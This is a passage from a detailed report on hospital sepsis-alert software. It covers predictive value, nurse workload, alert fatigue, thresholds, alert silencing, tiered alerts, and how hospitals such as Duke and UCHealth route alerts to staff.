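| Flagged patients | 188 | 50 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 25 | 11 |
| PPV, by the formula | 13% | 22% |
| Nurse hours at 5 minutes each | 16 | 4 |
| Nurse hours at 15 minutes each | 47 | 13 |
| Nurse hours per sepsis case flagged, at 15 minutes each | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Wong and colleagues report a PPV of 20% for MetroHealth. The formula gives 22% because the published specificity is rounded.

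Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, which should raise Michigan's PPV, but Michigan's false-alarm rate of 17% was more than four times MetroHealth's. Michigan's PPV would be 39% if it had MetroHealth's specificity, and MetroHealth's would fall to 6% if it had Michigan's. A few points of specificity can therefore affect nurses more than a large difference in sepsis prevalence.

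Both hospitals recorded about 270 visits a day during the study. At these thresholds, Michigan's nurses would assess about 51 flagged patients a day and MetroHealth's about 13. At 15 minutes each, these assessments would take nearly 13 hours of nursing time a day at Michigan and a little over 3 at MetroHealth. These totals assume one alert per visit, so repeat alerts would increase them.

The alert workload is uneven. When Tuttle and colleagues ran version 2 silently, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours of a stay reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% of later scores. The emergency department would therefore handle much of the work, and a hospital-wide average would not show this.

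### The number needed to evaluate

The number needed to evaluate is how many alerts staff must check to find one true case. It equals 1 divided by the PPV, so a PPV of 20% means five alerts per true case. Like the PPV, it depends on how soon sepsis has to follow before an alert counts as true. Wong and colleagues calculated it for three time horizons, using every score above the threshold:

| Sepsis must begin within | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
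|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| The hospital stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Every row uses the same software and scores. With a longer horizon, more alerts count as true, so staff appear to need fewer alerts for each case, but their workload does not fall.

A hospital should match the time horizon to the response it expects, using 4 or 12 hours if an alert calls for an immediate bedside check and the whole stay if it puts the patient on a watchlist.

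Wong and colleagues describe the 12-hour result as 21 to 35 alerts that staff must manage or silence to catch one case. Staff may make fewer trips to the bedside than that, because one patient can set off repeated alerts. At one score every 15 minutes, a patient whose score stays high for three hours accounts for 12 alerts. To plan staffing, a hospital also needs a count of alerts with the repeats removed.

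When sepsis is very rare, even a model that ranks patients by risk extremely well leaves staff with a heavy workload. The Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (2026) describes models developed and tested on more than 1.6 million visits to children's emergency departments. Their AUROC was above 0.92, but at high-sensitivity thresholds staff would have to evaluate 45 to 68 children to find one who would develop sepsis within 48 hours.

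### What counts as alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response that follows repeated alerts, especially false ones. Researchers usually look for it in three measurements:

- the *override rate*, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss or do not follow
- the *acknowledgement rate*, the share to which someone records a response
- the *response time*, from the alert to the acknowledgement or to a nurse's arrival.

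All three can mislead. Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* dismissed Epic's alert when they were already evaluating the patient for sepsis, when they were not on the patient's main team, or when they had urgent care to provide. A high override rate may therefore mean that the alerts were poor and clinicians were right to dismiss them.

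Clinicians sometimes treat a patient before acknowledging the alert, so slow acknowledgement does not always mean slow treatment. In a small pilot, *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems*, clinicians typically took 169 minutes to acknowledge alerts in the record system and 102 minutes to acknowledge those sent by pager. In roughly four in ten of the cases that met the treatment bundle's goals, they acknowledged the alert only after finishing the bundle.

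A low score on a staff survey of alert fatigue could mean that the alerts are good or that staff ignore them. Some participants in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

### Does response fall as alerts accumulate?

The best evidence comes from two other kinds of alert: bedside monitor alarms, and the drug warnings and reminders in the health record.

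Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) studied monitor alarms by filming 36 nurses caring for 40 children over 210 hours (*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*). Reviewers judged that 87% of the alarms for clinical conditions in intensive care, and 99% on the ward, were non-actionable, meaning they called for neither an intervention nor a consultation. When no clinician was in the room, nurses took longer to respond to potentially critical alarms if the patient had set off more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours.

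Fatigue could explain this, but nurses may also have been busier at those times, and the sample was too small to adjust for workload. Experience with a particular child is another possible explanation, since a nurse who has just checked a restless toddler's loose sensor six times has some reason to expect that the seventh alarm has the same cause.

Emergency staff in Sweden slowed down much less. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 monitor alarms at three hospitals over two months. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. An extra 128 alarms an hour added one second to the median for the most severe alarms, while only about five extra added a second for the others. Staff apparently prioritised the most severe alarms, which they could distinguish because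 the monitors gave each level its own sound.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two possible causes of fatigue from alerts in the health record. One is *cognitive overload*, in which clinicians receive too much information to pick out what is relevant. The other is *desensitisation*, in which they respond less to the same alert as its novelty wears off. The study included 112 primary care clinicians, who received more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug warnings.

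The results supported overload as the explanation. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient was associated with a further 10% drop. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance also did not decline over the months after a new reminder went live, which is evidence against desensitisation, but only six new reminders were suitable for that test. The pattern for drug warnings was similar but less clear, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them to begin with.

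Because this comparison is between clinicians, it cannot prove that the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance, but it suggests that repeated reminders would be sensible to cut first.

Sepsis alerts are much less frequent than monitor alarms or reminders. The two busier Swedish departments had 17 or 18 monitor alarms per nurse per hour, and Ancker and colleagues' clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in two San Diego emergency departments that produced 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses closed only 5.9% of these alerts without acknowledging them, and their pattern of responses stayed steady over five months.

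Clinicians also respond to most alerts from TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), a machine-learning sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports 31,591 alerts across 469,419 visits to five hospitals, about 7 per 100 visits. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 53% of them within an hour, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. Henry and colleagues write that users of most other systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts, unless the hospital assigns dedicated staff.

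At Penn State's main teaching hospital, a rule-based sepsis alert appeared every time a doctor opened the chart of a patient who met its criteria. Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, surveyed the trainee doctors. Of the 80 who knew the alert, 62.5% said it fired too often and caused fatigue, and a third said nurses had also contacted them about the same alert. Only 13.7% of the invited trainees responded, and annoyed doctors may have been more likely to reply.

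None of these sepsis studies measured whether the same clinicians responded less as sepsis alerts accumulated. The two systems with good responses produced fewer and more accurate alerts, but they also had committed teams supporting them, so the lower alert volume may not explain the better response. The monitor and reminder studies still give a hospital good reason to count all the interruptions a nurse receives. A nurse who would easily notice a twice-a-month sepsis alert on a quiet ward could easily miss it among hundreds of alarms.

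### Raising the threshold or leaving patients out

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce alerts, but the software then misses more sepsis. At the thresholds in Wong and colleagues' comparison, it already misses 40% of the cases it can score. According to Tuttle and colleagues, Epic suggested a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of version 2 and expects each health system to choose its own afterwards.

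One way to set the threshold is to start from the number of alerts staff can handle. If nurses can assess 25 flagged patients a day, the hospital can use the silent run to find the threshold that produces 25 alerts a day, then check the sensitivity at that threshold. If that sensitivity is too low to be useful, the hospital needs more staff or a better score. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, chose a threshold for its general deterioration alert that produced only 2.8 alerts per 100 patients a day, according to *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*. In a hospital with 300 inpatients, that would be eight or nine alerts a day.

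Setting a higher threshold for older patients would reduce the alert workload, but it would also miss cases in the group that has the most sepsis. Older patients set off many of the false alarms, yet in Tuttle and colleagues' results, an alert on a patient over 69 was almost as likely to be correct as one on a patient aged 34 to 69 (PPV 13.7% compared with 15.6%).

Excluding whole units can be easier to justify. Partners HealthCare, the Massachusetts hospital group now called Mass General Brigham, used a rule-based alert before it tested Epic's version 2. According to Partners' *PHS Sepsis Best Practice Alert (BPA) Criteria and Logic*, the alert did not fire in intensive care, where every patient has severely abnormal signs and staff already watch them closely. It also excluded patients who had surgery in the previous 24 hours and those receiving comfort care only. Version 2's weaker accuracy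 in intensive care supports the first exclusion. The surgical exclusion means the alert cannot detect sepsis on the first day after an operation, when infection is still possible but pain, blood loss and anaesthesia make vital signs hard to interpret.

Staff can identify and remove the causes of some false alarms. Routine respiratory treatments set off about 15% of the sepsis alerts in intensive care at Mott Children's Hospital in Michigan, according to *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*. Reviewing a few dozen false alerts may reveal a similar pattern at other hospitals, and correcting it does not reduce sensitivity if the rule targets only the treatment.

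Hospitals could also suppress alerts about patients already receiving treatment. Among the 67 Penn State trainees who found the tools unhelpful, 69% complained of such alerts, and a third wanted a way to record that treatment was under way. But an order for one antibiotic does not mean that the rest of the bundle is complete, so a hospital that suppresses the alert at that point needs another way to track the remaining tasks.

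After feedback from clinicians, the developers of TREWS reduced doubtful alerts by holding every alert until the record contained a sign of organ dysfunction that a doctor could verify. Henry and colleagues think this contributed to clinicians' trust. Waiting also shortens the lead time somewhat, so it suits a hospital whose main problem is ignored alerts better than one whose main problem is late recognition.

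### Tiered alerts

A tiered system gives different alerts for different levels of danger. Partners used three:

| Tier | What set it off | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| At risk | Signs of possible infection with abnormal vital signs, taking account of risk factors such as cancer or diabetes | Tests for organ dysfunction; timely antibiotics or fluids if needed |
| Sepsis | Signs of possible infection with organ dysfunction, such as a lactate above 2.0 | The sepsis bundle |
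| Septic shock | Signs of infection with low blood pressure that persists for more than three hours | Aggressive fluids or vasopressors, and possibly intensive care |

If a patient met the criteria for several tiers at once, only the highest alert fired. The lowest tier required more abnormal vital signs on a ward than in the emergency department, because ward patients are sicker to begin with.

The Swedish monitor data suggest that tiers could help, because staff kept answering severe alarms quickly even when the total number of alarms rose. But staff have to be able to tell the tiers apart at a glance, and the lowest tier can still produce many false alarms. Partners' document describes pilot testing and warns that the alerts will flag some patients without sepsis, but it gives no accuracy figures for individual tiers.

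### Silencing, and what it can hide

Silencing suppresses further alerts on a patient for a set time after one fires. The case for it is strong when repeat alerts add no new information. One physician told Henry and colleagues that the alert that TREWS replaced was "irritating" because it kept prompting doctors to reorder lactate, even after they had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

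Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert. This substantially reduced the number of alerts at all four health systems, and they recommend that hospitals adopt some form of silencing. They also point out that silencing cannot make the remaining alerts more accurate, and the PPV stayed low in their simulation.

Tuttle and colleagues found that temporarily silencing alerts can make predictions less accurate. When they muted alerts for eight hours whenever a score reached 25, the prediction-level AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early in the stay, and the silence that follows covers the hours when a true alert would have been most useful.

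An invented patient shows how this happens:

| Time | What happens | With an eight-hour silence |
|---|---|---|
| 08:30 | A man with vomiting and a fast pulse scores 31; a nurse finds dehydration and no sign of infection | Alert fires; silence begins |
| 12:00 | He develops a fever | |
| 12:15 | His score rises to 58 | No alert |
| 16:30 | His score is still high | Silence ends; alert fires |
| 17:00 | He meets the criteria for sepsis | |

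Nobody made a mistake at 08:30, but the silence reduced the warning staff had before he met the criteria from nearly five hours to half an hour.

In the hospitals Tuttle and colleagues studied, alerts and sepsis were both most common early in the stay, so an eight-hour pause in alerts that starts soon after arrival covers much of the period when sepsis usually appears.

The fall in AUROC probably overstates the harm to patients. When every score is evaluated, muted scores can count against the model even if its first alert was correct. For example, if the model alerts staff three hours before sepsis begins, its later scores are muted, but staff have already been warned. Tuttle and colleagues also used version 2 without local training, and they describe their explanation as likely but did not test it separately.

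Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, muted their model for six hours after each alarm in testing and still reported AUROCs from 0.925 to 0.953. But they counted an alarm as true if it came 4 to 48 hours before sepsis, whereas Tuttle and colleagues looked only eight hours ahead. With the 48-hour limit, the 08:30 alert in the example would count as true and the silence would have hidden nothing. Whether silencing looks harmless therefore depends heavily on how long a nurse can be expected to act on one warning.

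A hospital can keep most of the benefit of silencing alerts while still allowing a new one if the patient gets worse. At Partners, acknowledging an alert suppressed alerts of the same or a lower tier for 48 hours, but a higher-tier alert could still fire. A system based on a single score could do something similar by alerting again if the score rises well above the level that set off the first alert. In the example, the nurse would then have received an alert at 12:15 for the jump from 31 to 58.

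Other designs pause the alert for a period that depends on what the clinician found. In the emergency department described in *Diagnostic accuracy of a screening electronic alert tool for severe sepsis*, the alert paused for 48 hours if staff suspected severe sepsis and for 24 hours if the patient did not have it. The 48-hour pause is reasonable because treatment should be under way, but the 24-hour pause is riskier because a patient without sepsis at 08:30 could develop it by midnight.

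Staff also have to know how to suppress repeat alerts. At Mott, an alert repeated until the nurse completed the screening form as designed, and incomplete forms caused some of the excess alerts. At Penn State, giving a reason why the patient did not need treatment suppressed the alert for a time, but the screen did not show this, and 45% of the trainees who were familiar with the alert did not know they could suppress it.

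Before choosing a rule, a hospital can apply several versions to the scores from its silent run. For each version, it should count the alerts removed and the sepsis patients who would lose their last useful warning or get it much later, because AUROC alone does not measure that trade-off.

### Models that decline to score a patient

Shashikumar and colleagues took a different approach to false alarms. Their model, COMPOSER, developed at the University of California San Diego, can withhold a score when a patient's data look unlike anything in its training records, whereas an ordinary model would still produce one. The data might look unfamiliar because of a mistyped blood pressure, many missing laboratory results, or a kind of patient the original hospital rarely treated.

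COMPOSER uses a method called *conformal prediction*, which works in four steps:

1. A neural network condenses the patient's measurements, and how recently staff took them, into a shorter set of numbers.
2. The software compares these numbers with two stored collections of past examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it.
3. If the new case does not resemble either collection closely enough, by a statistical limit set in advance, the software labels it *indeterminate* and gives no score.
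4. Otherwise, the rest of the network calculates the risk of sepsis.

The developers trained and tested COMPOSER on 515,720 patients from emergency departments and intensive care units at two academic centres. The model rejected about 20% of the time windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with sepsis, giving them no score. In a typical test group, it rejected every relevant window for only 1.1% of patients with sepsis.

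In intensive care at the second hospital, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a standard neural network with the same inputs. In a 20-bed unit, that is one false alarm every 70 minutes instead of one every 10 minutes. Nurses would receive far fewer alarms, but each one would be only slightly more likely to be correct, with a PPV of 24.3% compared with 23.0%.

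How much COMPOSER reduced false alarms compared with Epic's commercial alert of the time depended on the unit. In intensive care at the first hospital, COMPOSER produced 78% fewer. In the emergency department, the two systems' false alarm rates were almost the same, at 0.047 and 0.050 per patient-hour. The developers did not optimise COMPOSER for general wards, where staff take fewer measurements and the missing data could lead it to classify more patients as indeterminate.

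Some of the remaining false alarms may have been worth a visit. About half were for patients who had another serious problem or risk within 72 hours, such as a suspected infection without organ failure or the need for a ventilator. A later version, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, adds a second check when COMPOSER's score falls in a range where the PPV is low. A language model evaluates 19 possible diagnoses, including severe sepsis and conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure and pulmonary embolism.

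Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that when the software withholds a score, it is not obvious how staff should treat the indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. They suggest separating these cases by cause, so that too many missing results might prompt a recommendation for more laboratory tests. At a minimum, the screen should show that the software has not scored the patient, because a nurse could easily read a blank space as reassurance.

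## Choosing who receives the alert and what they must do

A sepsis alert needs to reach someone who has time to assess the patient and someone who can order treatment, and these are often different people. The bedside nurse sees the patient most often but usually needs an order before giving antibiotics. The physician can write that order but may have twenty other patients. A nurse in a remote monitoring centre has time to read the chart but cannot examine the patient. Whichever recipient a hospital chooses, that person usually has to pass the alert on before treatment can start, which can cause a delay.

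In US hospitals, a *provider* is anyone who can diagnose and order treatment, including physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

| First recipient | First assessment | Who orders treatment | Where delay arises | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse | Nurse, in person | Provider, unless a standing order applies | Opening the chart, then reaching the provider | The nurse is busy or does not pass the alert on |
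| Physician | Physician, often from the chart | The same physician | Opening the chart, then getting to the patient | The physician dismisses one more pop-up |
| Nurse and physician together | Both, ideally at the bedside | Physician | Waiting until both are free | Alerts repeat while one waits for the other |
| Pharmacist | Medicines and chart only | Provider, unless a local agreement allows more | An extra call to someone who can see the patient | Nobody examines the patient |
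| Rapid-response nurse | Nurse, from the chart | The patient's own physician | Chart review, then reaching the physician | The physician resents the call or the nurse gives way |
| Remote centre | Nurse, from the chart and sometimes a camera | The patient's own provider | Screening, a call to the ward, then a bedside check | The centre screens out a true case or overloads the ward |

### Alerting the bedside nurse

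The two San Diego emergency departments that use COMPOSER send its alerts to the patient's nurse. Boussina and colleagues explain that an alert in the record appears only when someone opens the chart, and nurses open charts often. An emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and not open the right chart for some time.

The nurse can answer that there is no suspected infection, that sepsis treatment or tests are already in progress, or that she will notify the physician immediately. If she chooses the last answer, she can message the physician from inside the alert. Nurses chose this answer for about 55% of alerts.

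Those patients received antibiotics sooner. For an 80-year-old man with a given level of illness, the researchers' statistical model predicts 7.7 hours from triage to antibiotics if the nurse chose to notify the physician, and 14.5 hours if she suspected no infection. But nurses presumably notified physicians about the patients who looked infected, and such patients get antibiotics faster anyway. In the same model, patients whose nurse answered "no infection suspected" also received antibiotics about 13 hours sooner than those whose nurse gave no answer, although the confidence interval just includes no difference. Recording that a patient has no infection can hardly speed up antibiotics, so the call to the physician probably explains only part of the 6.8-hour difference.

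A hospital can also send alerts by phone instead of waiting for someone to open the chart. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* describes a hospital that routed its alerts to a telephone service and later to nurses' mobile phones. The time from triage to diagnosis fell after each change. Both changes were part of a wider improvement programme, so the phone alerts may not account for the whole reduction.

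When an alert goes to the nurse, the nurse still has to tell the provider. *System-Wide Evaluation of a Sepsis Bio-Surveillance Alert Application*, a doctoral nursing project by Shields, covers 34 hospitals in Arizona, California and Nevada that belong to one system and use the same alert. Nurses are supposed to notify the provider within 60 minutes, but the share of alerts for which they did so ranged from 19% at the lowest hospital to 81% at the highest. Some of the missing notifications may have been unnecessary because the emergency department had completed the bundle before the patient reached the ward. Still, a hospital that tracks only how often the alert fires can't tell how often its nurses pass it on.

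Shields also surveyed nurses about what stopped them from calling. Of 83 ward nurses whose answers she analysed, 60 said they notified the provider more than 90% of the time, and the survey ended there for them. The other 23 answered in full:

- Two-thirds had experienced negative interactions with providers when they reported an alert.
- Almost half did not believe that the alert improved sepsis care.
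- Almost 40% felt that their training was inadequate.
- More than 80% said that the alert did not harm their daily workflow.

For these nurses, the phone call seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the alert itself. However, the group is tiny, and chief nurses at each hospital chose whom to survey. Nurses may also overestimate how often they call. At the hospitals that responded, they estimated their notification rate at 80% on average, compared with a recorded 68%, though the difference could be due to chance.

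Not all nurses want to receive the alert first. *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022) reports interviews with six bedside nurses and nine providers at the University of Pennsylvania's health system, all with less than ten years of inpatient experience. Some nurses thought the alert would be more useful to the person who writes the orders. One pointed out that a night-shift provider may never see the patient unless a nurse raises a concern.

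Others found an alert useful in getting a provider's attention. An earlier system at Penn required the nurse to notify the charge nurse, who runs the shift. It also required a member of the medical team to come to the bedside at once and agree a plan. A junior nurse with a vague worry may find it easier to call a senior doctor if hospital policy requires the call. But clinicians were lukewarm about these compulsory meetings, particularly when they disagreed with the alert.

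### Alerting the physician, or both at once

Sending the alert straight to a physician removes one handover, but many physicians already ignore pop-ups. The Penn State trainees who complained about repeated alerts received them directly. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023.

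TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system with the high response rate, gives the nurse and the provider a shared page in the patient's record. The page has one section for the nurse's assessment, one for the provider's evaluation and one for treatment. Everyone can see all three, but only providers can place orders. The provider confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information is available.

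For a 2022 study of how clinicians responded to TREWS, Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital. Both groups described the software as a "second pair of eyes". In the emergency department, it helped them decide whom to see next, and a nurse said staff tried to get flagged patients to a provider sooner or start some of the work at triage. Physicians wanted to examine the patient to confirm the alert, and they made the diagnosis themselves. Several clinicians worried that colleagues would come to rely on the software and stop assessing patients properly.

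All seven nurses worked in emergency or critical care, where a physician is usually close by, so their interviews provide little evidence about nurses working on general wards at night.

The other study measured responses at five hospitals over two years. Smith summarises its main result for the American Medical Association in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*. The first antibiotic order came nearly two hours sooner when a provider confirmed the alert within three hours than when providers dismissed it, confirmed it later or never addressed it. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but providers probably still confirm the most obvious cases fastest.

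Providers in the emergency department and those who had recently handled another alert were the most likely to respond in time. When patients did have sepsis, providers were more likely to dismiss alerts that came in the evening or overnight. A hospital could use these findings to decide where to assign backup. Staff on a ward that gets one alert a month have little chance to get used to them, and at night they have fewer people to ask.

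One children's emergency department requires a joint decision. According to *IPSO Reminders* (2023), a one-page instruction sheet for staff, the alert fires when a child's sepsis score reaches 8 or when a baby under one year old has a temperature below 36°C. It repeats every 15 minutes until the nurse records the outcome of a *huddle*, a short meeting in which the team decides whether to treat for sepsis. The alerts also stop if the score falls below 8 or the baby's temperature returns to normal.

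The sheet makes an exception for trauma rooms, where the provider is already nearby. The nurse tells the provider directly instead of sending a page, and both record the decision. If the team is resuscitating the child, the nurse can defer the huddle, and the alert returns after 30 minutes.

This design makes it hard for anyone to forget the patient, but the reminders go to the nurse even when the physician is causing the delay. If a physician takes an hour to arrive, the nurse may see the alert four more times with no way to stop it. Sending the second or third reminder to the physician or the physician's backup would be fairer and probably faster.

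At the huddle, the nurse can enter the agreed antibiotics from a prepared list. The order automatically gets top priority, and a cabinet in the emergency department dispenses the drug if it is in stock. This removes a delay that a pharmacist would otherwise have to manage.

Pharmacists are better suited to a later, narrower alert than to the first one. A pharmacist can check an antibiotic's dose against the patient's kidney function and allergies, and can find out why a dose has not left the pharmacy. But someone else would still have to examine the patient and, in most cases, write the order. Sending the first alert to the pharmacy therefore adds a call before anyone has decided whether the patient has an infection. An alert that fires when an antibiotic order has gone unfilled for 20 minutes would make better use of the pharmacist's skills.

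### Rapid-response nurses at Duke

Duke University Hospital chose a go-between. An earlier alert there had caused considerable fatigue among frontline staff without improving outcomes, so Duke gave Sepsis Watch to the rapid-response nurses. They have critical-care experience and go wherever in the hospital a patient is deteriorating. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, describe how it has worked in the emergency department since November 2018:

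1. The software checks every five minutes for patients who already meet Duke's sepsis criteria, and recalculates everyone's risk each hour.
2. A rapid-response nurse with a tablet sees a black card for each patient who meets the criteria and a red card for each patient at high risk.
3. The nurse reads the patient's chart and phones the senior emergency physician.
4. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, emergency staff order and give the treatment.
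5. The rapid-response nurse follows the bundle on the tablet, chases unfinished items, and writes a note for the doctors who will take over the patient.

On an average day, in a department with roughly 200 visits, about 14 patients met the criteria and another 7 were at high risk. Duke set the threshold so that one nurse would receive at most four high-risk alerts an hour.

Sandhu and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency physicians in early 2019. Four of the 15 had helped to design the programme, which may have made their answers more favourable. Physicians said that a call from a person got their attention immediately, whereas they were more likely to ignore an alert in the record. But they also found the calls disruptive, especially when they learned nothing new from them. One said that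 ordering blood cultures always brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. This is an example of label leakage, because Duke's model uses clinicians' own actions as inputs.

Calls to the physician were also sometimes delayed. Most nurses got through without much trouble, but one described waiting an hour or two while the physician was resuscitating another patient. Some nurses waited for more results to appear in the chart before calling about a high-risk patient, because they did not feel confident with so little information. Waiting uses up the lead time the software was meant to provide.

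The rapid-response nurses had no authority over treatment and had not seen the patient. "I don't try to argue with them. They are the physician," one told the researchers. Deferring respects the judgement of the physician at the bedside, but it weakens the nurse's role as a second check when the physician has overlooked sepsis. If a hospital wants these nurses to catch such mistakes, it has to give them someone else to call.

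Duke changed several steps after launch. At first, the rapid-response nurse followed up on unfinished treatment by contacting the charge nurse at intake, who was supposed to tell the bedside nurse. Duke later had the rapid-response nurse call the bedside nurse directly. It also added a field to each patient's record naming the physician to call first. After the interviews, it stopped requiring a call when the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment.

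### A remote centre at UCHealth

UCHealth, a Colorado health system that then had 12 hospitals, first sent alerts to bedside nurses but had to abandon this. It had customised Epic's sepsis and general deterioration models and set them to be very sensitive. According to UCHealth's *Artificial intelligence and human skill combine to help patients avoid ICU* (2022), the models flagged 61 patients a day for every one or two who deteriorated.

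The Colorado Sun reported in 2023 that a three-month pilot did not find more sepsis cases or find them sooner. Ward staff told the project's leaders that they were too busy with patients who were already sick to think about who might be sick in 12 hours. Some nurses were so busy that they wrote vital signs on their arms and entered them at the end of the shift, which set off a burst of alerts when some of the measurements were hours old.

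UCHealth then sent the alerts to its Virtual Health Center, an office staffed around the clock by a critical-care physician and four critical-care nurses. Each nurse watches up to 500 patients. When an alert arrives, the nurse reads the chart, may look into the room through a camera, and decides whether to call the ward. The nurse can also summon the hospital's sepsis or emergency team. The centre's nursing director argued that its staff's experience was part of the benefit, because a single hospital's response team might see a deterioration only every 15 to 20 days.

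UCHealth says more than half of the patients the centre calls about after this screening deteriorate within 12 hours. The time to give fluids fell from 96 minutes to 19, and the time to give antibiotics from 94 minutes to 45. These are UCHealth's own before-and-after figures, without a comparison group, and other changes could have contributed. UCHealth has not said how many patients deteriorate after the remote nurses screen them out. A hospital that copies this arrangement should count these patients, because the ward may never learn that the software flagged them.

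Kaiser Permanente also uses a central team. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, who receives the team's calls and serves on his hospital's rapid-response team, told Scientific American for *AI enters the exam room* that roughly half of its alerts are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser responded that its tools support clinicians, who make the decisions, and that it rigorously tests and monitors the tools.

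Mitchell's figure is one nurse's estimate, but it is close to the result that UCHealth presents as a success. An alert that is right half the time is far better than Epic's version 2, whose alerts Wong and colleagues found were right 13% to 26% of the time before any human screening, but it can still be a burden if the ward has no one to spare. Screening reduces the number of calls, but the nurse who takes the call still has to stop what she is doing, and a strict rule means that she cannot put a sicker patient first.

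### The work that alert counts leave out

The earlier estimates of nurse hours assumed 5 or 15 minutes for each assessment, but assessments in the programmes above came with a lot of other work.

A recipient who does not know the patient must review the chart first. Duke's nurses read the reason for the visit, the medical history, laboratory results, medications and the emergency staff's notes before they called. If the review and call took 15 minutes per patient, 21 patients a day would take more than five hours of a nurse's time, and that nurse also has to respond to emergencies elsewhere in the hospital. Follow-up calls about late antibiotics or a missing lactate would take more time.

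*Persuading the physician* takes skill as well as time. Duke's nurses avoided calling just before a shift change, asked whether it was a good moment, and mentioned details from the chart to show they had read it. Some physicians asked why the software had flagged a patient, but the nurses could not tell them because Sepsis Watch provides no reasons. Early on, some physicians feared that a recorded call would expose them to a lawsuit if they chose not to treat. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, describe the nurses' efforts as repair work because the software disrupts the usual relations between staff, and people have to mend them before it can function. HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* reports Elish and Watkins's finding that this work is difficult and emotional and affects nurses' well-being.

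Nurses also grouped several patients into one call to avoid annoying the physician, which can delay care. If a nurse holds a call about a patient flagged at 14:00 until she has reviewed two more at 14:40, the first patient has lost 40 minutes.

*Documentation* continues after the decision. Duke's nurses sorted each patient into a list and wrote an event note for those who needed treatment. They also kept a paper template alongside the tablet because the first version of the software did not hold everything they needed. In the children's emergency department's trauma rooms, the nurse and the provider must each record the same decision. A hospital can reduce this work by using one entry as the response to the alert, the clinical record and the data for its quality report.

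The effects of *leaving other patients* are the hardest to measure. If a nurse with five patients spends 20 minutes on a false alarm, the record shows the assessment but not the pain medicine that came late or the patient who got out of bed without help. To find such effects, a hospital would have to ask nurses what they put off, or compare the timing of routine care on shifts with many alerts and with few.

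### What a clear assignment of responsibility contains

A policy that tells staff to "notify the provider" leaves a nurse to work out whom to call, how long to wait and what to do if the answer seems wrong. In Shields's survey, nurses complained of unclear protocols and of providers who did not know how to respond. A usable assignment names a role and a backup for every step. One possible assignment for the 71-year-old surgical patient in the opening example is below. Its time limits are illustrative, and a ward should test whether its staff can meet them.

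| Question | Example of an answer |
|---|---|
| Who receives the alert? | The patient's nurse, or the charge nurse if there is no response in 10 minutes |
| What does the first assessment include? | New vital signs, mental state, urine output and the wound, within 15 minutes |
| Whom does the nurse call? | The surgical resident named in the record |
| What if nobody answers? | The senior surgeon after 10 minutes, or the rapid-response team at once if blood pressure falls |
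| Who decides about treatment? | The resident, who records sepsis, no sepsis, or a time to reassess |
| What if the nurse still disagrees? | She may call the rapid-response team without the resident's permission |
| Who looks after her other patients? | The charge nurse, until she returns |
| May she delay the assessment? | Yes, for a sicker patient, if she tells the charge nurse, who finds someone else |
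| Who finishes the bundle? | Whoever is the patient's nurse when each task falls due |
| What ends the alert? | The recorded decision, although a marked rise in the score triggers a new alert |

Responsibility for the remaining tasks has to be passed on when the shift changes. This patient's second lactate is due by 21:25, but the nurse who saw the alert goes home at 19:00. She should name the task and its deadline at handover, and the resident should tell the night team what has been decided and what would change the plan. If a remote centre or rapid-response nurse is also following the bundle, the policy should specify who reminds the ward and who carries out the test. Otherwise each may assume the other has done it.

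## Deciding which clinical tasks software may start

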